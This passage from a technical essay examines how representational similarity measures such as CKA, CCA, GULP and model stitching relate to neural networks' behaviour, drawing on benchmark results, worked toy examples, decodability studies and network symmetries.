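| Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

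The output columns are rank correlations. The shortcut columns are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly and chance level is about 0.29 for three groups of five.

GULP separated the image classifiers well but did badly on BERT, where it ranked 22nd or 23rd out of 24 in five of the six tests. These results are weak evidence of how GULP performs as a ridge-based measure, because Klabunde and colleagues ran it with λ = 0. At that setting GULP is a form of CCA, so its scores are close to those of PWCCA.

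The text example was also a difficult case for any form of CCA, because the SST-2 validation set has only 872 sentences and BERT's layers have 768 units. Two unrelated layers of that size would have an expected mean squared CCA of 0.88, which leaves little room to detect real differences. A ridge penalty would have reduced this problem, so a rerun with several values of λ could change GULP's ranking considerably.

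The two substitutes also have limits. Models that differ only in their seeds tend to have similar accuracies, so the differences a measure has to predict may be small and noisy. Klabunde and colleagues point out that differences in predictions can come from the final classifier rather than the representation. They also acknowledge that models with identical behaviour may work differently inside, which could confound the tests based on groups.

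Those group tests also fit readout-based measures poorly because a network that ignores the coloured dot when classifying an image may still encode the dot's colour. If a readout can decode the colour equally well from networks that use it and networks that don't, a readout-based measure should rate them as similar in that respect, but ReSi would count that rating as a failure.

Later work has not found a measure that is best overall either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reran ReSi with new measures that compare several layers at once, and reports that how well similarity measures perform depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tests whether measures separate networks by architecture and training method, and notes that different measures often conflict. A measure's ability to separate architectures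 is weak evidence that it reflects function, since even untrained networks cluster by architecture.

### Lowering CKA without changing the classifications

The benchmarks show how scores and behaviour are related in ordinary networks, but not how far the two can diverge. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the points in a layer move together. Take a centered layer, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

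(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/E‖x‖²) × √R,

where m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and R is the original layer's participation ratio. When c is large, almost all the variance in the altered layer lies along the direction of the move. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original layer encodes the distinction between the two sets of inputs.

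In the invented layer of four photographs, we can move the two daytime photographs further from the night ones along unit 2. The formula then gives a limit of 0.24, even though the same thresholds still separate day from night and dogs from trucks. After centering, this move only stretches unit 2, so mean squared CCA remains 1. In a layer of p units, such a move leaves at least p − 1 canonical correlations at 1. The result therefore concerns readouts that are sensitive to scale, and GULP with a moderate λ would also change substantially.

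Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both the original and the altered activations. Moving just one image's activation vector far enough also made CKA very low. If that vector initially has typical length and the layer has R = 100, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the vector is moved farther.

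They then retrained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they maximised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they minimised it. They also made the heat map of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a sword, with little loss of accuracy. In the network with maximised similarities, training had moved some images of a single class far from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the objective did not explicitly require this.

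High CKA can be misleading too. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of one trained on random labels. But the networks' filters looked completely different, and linear probes confirmed that the layers were not equally useful.

These experiments show that we cannot infer from a low CKA that two networks classify inputs differently, or from a high one that their features are equally useful. They don't contradict the interpretation of CKA as an average over readout tasks, because a network can keep its accuracy on one task while the CKA reader's predictions change on many others. They also don't show how often such changes occur in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may not encounter them, and advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown.

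Noise can also make CKA a misleading measure of the information in a layer. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations with the same k-dimensional signal, one of which also contains strong random noise spread over many units. For P inputs, their CKA is at most of the order of √(k/P), or about 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs. When both representations consist of noise, CKA can instead be too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* recounts that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of units per input grows. In both cases the noise brings XXᵀ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so CKA is high between two noisy layers but low between a noisy layer and a low-dimensional signal.

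### Optimising data towards a high score

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted synthetic data step by step to raise its similarity to neural recordings from five experiments on monkeys. They also checked whether a decoder could recover the task variables, such as what the animal had seen, from the synthetic data.

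Cloos and colleagues optimised data to match neural recordings under different similarity measures. CKA and linear regression could give high scores before the task variables were decodable from the optimised data. The optimisation reproduced the direction of highest variance first, but it captured low-variance directions much earlier under the angular form of Procrustes distance than under CKA. They found no single score that marked a good match, because the level needed varied with the measure and the dataset.

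In the example with one strong direction and 100 weak ones, synthetic data that reproduces only the strong direction has a CKA of 0.995 with the recordings, but a normalised Procrustes similarity of 0.71. A task variable encoded in the weak directions would be missing from the synthetic data. Its absence would hardly affect the CKA reader's predictions, but a decoder that can amplify weak directions would find the variable only in the recordings.

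This experiment shows what kinds of data can reach a given score, but it doesn't show what trained networks usually do. Training a network on the animal's task favours encoding the task variables, whereas the synthetic data were optimised only for the score. The result is most relevant when researchers select or train models to resemble the brain, because the score then becomes a target.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks exactly and conclude more generally that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. The second case is easy to construct by giving two copies of a hidden layer different output weights. It is not a problem for a readout-based measure, which measures what a new readout could extract rather than what the existing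 output weights do.

They also find that a network has less of this freedom if it must be robust to noise in its weights, because its representation then has to be specific to the task. Noise in the output weights does more damage when hidden activations are large, and noise in the input weights does more damage when the output weights are large, so the network can't stretch its hidden representation freely and compensate in the output weights. A similarity score may therefore carry some information about robustness even when it carries little about the outputs.

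### What successful stitching can hide

Stitching seems to avoid these difficulties, because it tests whether the later layers of a real network can use another network's activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) kept the connecting map simple so that it would align the two networks without improving them. They connected networks trained from different random weights with minimal loss of accuracy. Stitching also worked well between a network trained on ImageNet labels and one of the same architecture trained without labels. They argued that stitching was much better suited to studying representations than measures such as CKA.

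A simple map was not enough of a safeguard. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected small ResNets through convolutional maps and got high accuracy even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suggest that the map finds activations that differ from those the receiving network expects but lead to similar answers. This is plausible, because a late layer has already separated the classes, so the map may need to find only one pattern per class that the receiving network classifies correctly.

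Stitching in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega do, would catch many of these cases, because feeding an early layer into a late one is usually harder than the reverse. It would not help if the maps in both directions produced unnatural activations that happened to work.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways of training the stitching map. Task loss matching adjusts the map until the stitched network classifies well, while direct matching adjusts it to reproduce the receiving network's own activations. Direct matching therefore excludes maps that classify well but produce quite different activations. If the map is linear, direct matching is also an ordinary least-squares problem. Klabunde and colleagues note in their earlier survey that such a problem can be solved directly, whereas random variation in training a map can make stitching results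 unstable.

However, direct matching loses much of the connection to behaviour that made stitching attractive. Least squares penalises errors in the activations by their size, whether or not the later layers respond to them. A map can therefore reproduce 99% of the variance and still lose a low-variance direction that the receiving network's answers depend on.

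## Whether a downstream reader justifies an invariance

Stitching measures how well the later layers of a real network can use a given layer. CKA, CCA and GULP instead evaluate the layer through the predictions of a hypothetical linear reader, so they don't register changes to the layer that would not affect that reader. The lack of effect on this reader is a good reason to ignore a change only if the reader resembles whatever actually reads the layer, or whatever someone plans to train on it.

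### The case for a reader

Harvey and colleagues treat a linear readout as a simplified neural circuit, in which one downstream unit receives a layer's activations through connections of different strengths. Units in an artificial network also start with a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A single unit in the next layer could therefore pick up a signal that a linear readout can decode.

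A downstream reader also gives us a reason for an invariance. Rotating a cloud of points preserves its shape and stretching it does not, but geometry alone doesn't explain why a layer's shape should matter. It matters for a ridge reader because stretching the points changes the penalty on the weights needed to make the same predictions, while rotating them does not.

The penalty λ then sets how strongly large weights are penalized, and noise in the activations gives one way to choose it. Suppose each unit's activation carries independent noise of variance λ. On average, this noise adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error of a readout with weights w, which is exactly the ridge penalty. In a brain area, we could estimate the noise variance by showing the same photograph many times, and set λ to match. An artificial network usually gives the same activations every time, so by this argument its λ should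 be close to zero.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues had a more literal reader in mind. Engineers often fit a simple model to the representations of a pretrained network, such as the image and text model CLIP, to perform a new task. If that model is a ridge regression, it is the kind of reader GULP assumes.

### Consumers of representations

Philosophers have made a similar argument about what an internal state represents. A cell in a frog's visual system may respond to flies, but it also responds to other small dark spots, so correlation alone cannot settle which of these it represents. Ruth Millikan argued that we should look at the consumer, the part of the system that uses the signal. Any other information the signal happens to carry "drops out as entirely irrelevant", she concludes in a passage quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*. The consumer can be just one part of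 an animal. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’*, give the example of a cat's motor system, which uses signals about edge orientation from the visual cortex.

Harvey and colleagues cite the philosopher Rosa Cao's *Putting representations to use* (2022) when they suggest that decodable information may relate to a layer's function. Robins and De Brigard summarise Cao's view as permissive about what can count as a representation. On this view, a decoder is one of several probes for finding structure in neural activity, and a successful probe is preliminary evidence. But Cao also asks for evidence that the system uses the structure the probe extracts, and that manipulating that structure changes how the system functions.

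Millikan and Cao are both concerned with the actual users of a representation. Their arguments support judging a layer by what a downstream reader can decode from it, but they support using a hypothetical linear reader only as far as it resembles the real one.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas of representation that researchers often conflate. A state may carry information, carry useful information in a usable format, or carry information that the system actually uses. The paper places linear decoding and RSA under usability and stitching under use, and does not rank the three ideas. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference, some researchers said they thought about representations in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and none reported the reverse. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl,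 Walker and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a neural response's relation to a feature from the response's downstream effects.

### Decodable information that a network does not use

A readout can decode information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects, which represent each image patch with an activation vector called a token. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations did change the answer, although probes could decode little about the count from them.

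Elazar and colleagues tested the same distinction in 2021 by removing the information that a probe had found and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They found, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, adds that a probe may detect only a correlate of its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Decoding the Brain* argues that it is false to infer that information is represented because it can be decoded, an inference it calls the "decoder's dictum".

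These findings matter for similarity measures because an average over random tasks includes many that neither network performs. The score can therefore be low for networks that rely on the same features but carry different unused ones, or high for networks that carry the same features but rely on different ones.

The best reply is that a readout-based measure compares the information available, and that unused information can become useful later. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound, which has almost no effect on how they respond to the language until they learn what the phrase means. Similarly, fine-tuning can make a network use features it didn't use before. The reply is convincing if we want to know what someone could build on a layer, but it doesn't help a researcher who takes a high CKA as evidence that two networks work in the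 same way.

Penalizing a readout's weights can make it less likely to rely on unused directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that sampling noise gives even an unused direction a small covariance with the target. Least squares divides this covariance by the direction's variance, which can be tiny. With 100 inputs, a direction of variance 0.0001 will typically have a chance covariance of about 0.001 with a target of variance 1. That covariance gives the direction a least-squares weight of about 10, but a ridge weight of only about 0.01 with λ = 0.1.

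The faint direction has little effect on the least-squares predictions, but it can dominate the weight vector. When it does, changing the network's activations along that vector mostly moves them in a direction that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* therefore suggests choosing the penalty that makes interventions along the readout's direction most faithful, rather than the one that gives the best decoding.

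### A faint direction that the next layer amplifies

A network may also depend on a direction that a ridge readout shrinks heavily. Suppose that a layer's first unit outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for trucks, while its second outputs +0.1 by day and −0.1 at night. The next layer copies unit 1 and multiplies unit 2 by 10, so both distinctions are equally large in its output. A least-squares readout of the first layer recovers both completely. But with that layer's total variance scaled to 1 and λ = 0.1, a ridge readout recovers 91% of a dog-or-truck target and 9% of a day-or-night target.

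The table shows the effects of four changes to this layer. The distances are GULP distances between the original layer and the changed one, with λ = 0 for least squares. The next layer keeps its old weights, and the sign of its output gives the day-or-night answer.

| Change to the layer | Least-squares distance | Ridge distance (λ = 0.1) | Next layer's day-or-night answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | Wrong on two of four photographs |
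| Multiply unit 2 by 10 | 0 | 0.75 | Correct on all four |
| Set unit 2 to zero | 1 | 0.09 | None, because the output is always zero |
| Add a third unit that the next layer ignores | 1 | 0.84 | Correct on all four |

(The third unit gives +1 for "dog by day" and "truck at night" and −1 for the other two photographs.)

The stretch leaves every answer correct and the deletion destroys the day-or-night signal, yet the ridge distance is eight times as large for the stretch. This could be reasonable if the layer is noisy. A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 in each unit, about three times the size of the faint signal, so multiplying the signal by 10 before the noise enters would make it far easier to read. In a network without noise, the next layer can amplify the faint signal itself, and the ridge distance is misleading about which changes matter for that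 layer.

The least-squares reader and the next layer give the same result for the stretch and the deletion. They differ on the third unit because the least-squares reader includes a distinction that the next layer never uses. We could correct this by comparing readouts only on the tasks that the next layer performs, which here are dog-or-truck and day-or-night. The third unit would then no longer affect the least-squares result, but the deletion still would. Identifying those tasks requires knowing the next layer's weights, which is easy for an artificial network but rarely possible for a brain.

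The rotation spoils the next layer's outputs because that layer's weights stay fixed, while the measures refit their readouts. But a reader with fixed weights would be too strict for comparing two networks, since it would fail even if they differed only in the order of their units. Refitting is reasonable because each network's training also fitted a next layer to that network's own representation. However, training fits the next layer for one purpose, whereas GULP and CKA refit the readout for every possible target. This difference matters less in transfer learning, where the engineer fits a new readout and doesn't use the original next layer.

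### Nonlinear and more powerful readers

A unit in the next layer usually applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument for ignoring rotations still holds, because rotating the incoming weights along with the layer leaves the nonlinear function's input unchanged.

But the nonlinearity can change the distances between layers. In the invented layer, no linear readout can separate "dog by day" and "truck at night" from the other two photographs, but a readout with one more stage can. If one ReLU unit receives the sum of the two centered activations and another receives minus that sum, their outputs add up to 3 for this pair and to 1 for the others. Adding a unit for this distinction to the layer would therefore let a linear reader decode something new, but a reader with one more stage could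 already decode it.

Baker and colleagues point out that, for brains, linear decoding may be too restrictive or not restrictive enough. It is too restrictive in that a single neuron can compute nonlinear functions. But neurons also typically have sparse connections, so a neuron with only a few inputs may be unable to read a signal that a rotation has spread over many cells. This sparsity casts doubt on ignoring rotations and favours a reader that uses few units, such as one with an L1 penalty.

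If we allow the reader too many stages, almost every layer becomes equivalent. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to recognise objects, and the rest of the visual system can extract it. Baker and colleagues note that one could say a person's retina represents object identity for that person but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only to someone with the key. Similarly, if the reader for each layer of an artificial network is the rest of the network, every layer supports the network's own task equally well, because all the readers produce the same output.

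Limiting the reader to one further stage avoids this problem and fits the original argument, which was about the layer immediately downstream. Neuroscientists often call information explicit when a single plausible stage of processing can extract it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related proposal to interpret a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. For similarity measures, this would mean reporting how powerful a reader must be before two layers look alike. Layers that look alike to a linear reader are similar in a stronger sense than layers that look alike only to a deep network.

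### Who chooses the tasks and the penalty

Anyone using a readout-based measure has to choose the reader's power, its penalty and its tasks, which may bring back the arbitrariness the approach was meant to remove. Baker and colleagues say that studies of usability offer no way to settle disagreements about which tasks matter, and that a comprehensive theory of collections of tasks remains an open challenge. In one of their examples, a rat looks for food in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the task is to follow the corridors, but useful if the rat could climb out.

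Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard an adjustable λ as an advantage because varying it shows the relationships among networks at several resolutions. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of predictors a "crucial design freedom" that lets users fit the comparison to their application. Both replies work well when there is an application to settle the choice, but an exploratory comparison has none.

The older measures also depend on these choices, but only implicitly. CKA, for example, assumes isotropic tasks and the limit of a very strong penalty. Once we state the assumptions, we can test how much a conclusion depends on them. In the example with the faint direction, the stretch is the smaller change when λ is close to zero and the larger one when λ = 0.1. The two distances are equal at a λ of about 0.01, roughly the variance of the faint direction. A conclusion about which change is larger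 should therefore include the range of λ for which it holds.

The noise in a layer, the penalty in a planned regression and the faithfulness of interventions each give a reason to choose a particular λ, but the values may differ. The best λ for interventions could also differ between two networks or targets, while a GULP distance uses one λ for both networks and all tasks.

### The same function with a different geometry

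Even a well-chosen reader may reveal little about what a network computes. Harvey and colleagues concede this at the outset, citing two results. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) showed that recurrent networks with different architectures performed the same task with similar dynamical algorithms but different representational geometry. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed that the complexity of a feature and the order in which a network learns its tasks can bias the geometry of its representations.

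A bias towards simple features would have a large effect on CKA. Suppose two networks each encode a simple feature with 90% of a layer's variance and a harder one with 10%, and their tasks depend equally on both. CKA is 0.99 if the networks share the simple feature but have unrelated harder ones, and 0.01 if they share the harder feature but have unrelated simple ones. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 in both cases.

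The difference in variance affects a reader that is penalized for large weights, since the simple feature can be decoded with smaller ones. This doesn't show that the simple feature matters more to the network, because later layers may amplify the harder one, as in the example of day and night.

### Symmetries that leave the function unchanged

A rival justification for an invariance appeals to the network's function instead of a downstream reader. On this view, a comparison should ignore a change to a layer if changes to the surrounding weights can produce it while keeping the network's output the same for every input. Yao and colleagues make this kind of argument about attention queries, since a change to the keys can offset a transformation of the queries.

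In a ReLU layer, we can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. The unit's activations double, but the next layer receives the same input. Any positive factor works, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. We can also reorder the units and their weights without changing what the next layer receives. The next layer could undo a rotation, but the ReLU layer generally could not produce the rotated activations, because a rotation usually makes some of them negative and a ReLU never outputs negative values.

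The changes that a network can absorb therefore depend on where the layer is:

| Place in the network | Changes that other weights can absorb | Comparison with a ridge reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with no nonlinearity | All invertible linear maps | The ridge reader ignores only some of these |
| ReLU layer | Reordering units and rescaling each by a positive factor | The two agree on reordering and uniform scaling only |
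| Residual stream with root-mean-square normalisation | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | The two agree |

(The table assumes that GULP rescales each layer to a common total variance, so uniform scaling makes no difference to its ridge reader.)

The last row applies to Transformers that divide each activation vector by its root-mean-square size before a block reads it. We first merge any per-unit scaling factors into the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. Because rotation does not change a vector's size, we can then rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to keep the network's output the same. Both this symmetry and a ridge reader support invariance to rotation, but for different reasons.

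The symmetries of a ReLU layer justify ignoring separate rescalings of the units but not rotations, while a ridge readout justifies the opposite. No compromise between CCA and CKA can have both invariances, because a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and separate rescalings has the same invariance as CCA.

Symmetry also determines only whether two layers count as the same. A downstream reader also gives a distance between layers that differ, even when their networks have different designs and compute different functions. Symmetry also fails to relate some pairs of networks that compute the same function. For example, adding a unit with zero outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but no rescaling or reordering of the original units can produce the larger layer.

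Symmetry is a better guide than a downstream reader for deciding whether a score reflects what the network computes or an arbitrary setting of its weights. If we can change a score by rescaling ReLU units and adjusting the next layer to compensate, the score is not a property of the function. It may still be informative, because two networks related by such a rescaling give identical outputs but can respond differently to noise in their activations and can diverge with further training. Both differences are a reason to let the score depend on the scale of the units, as it does when the readout penalizes large weights.
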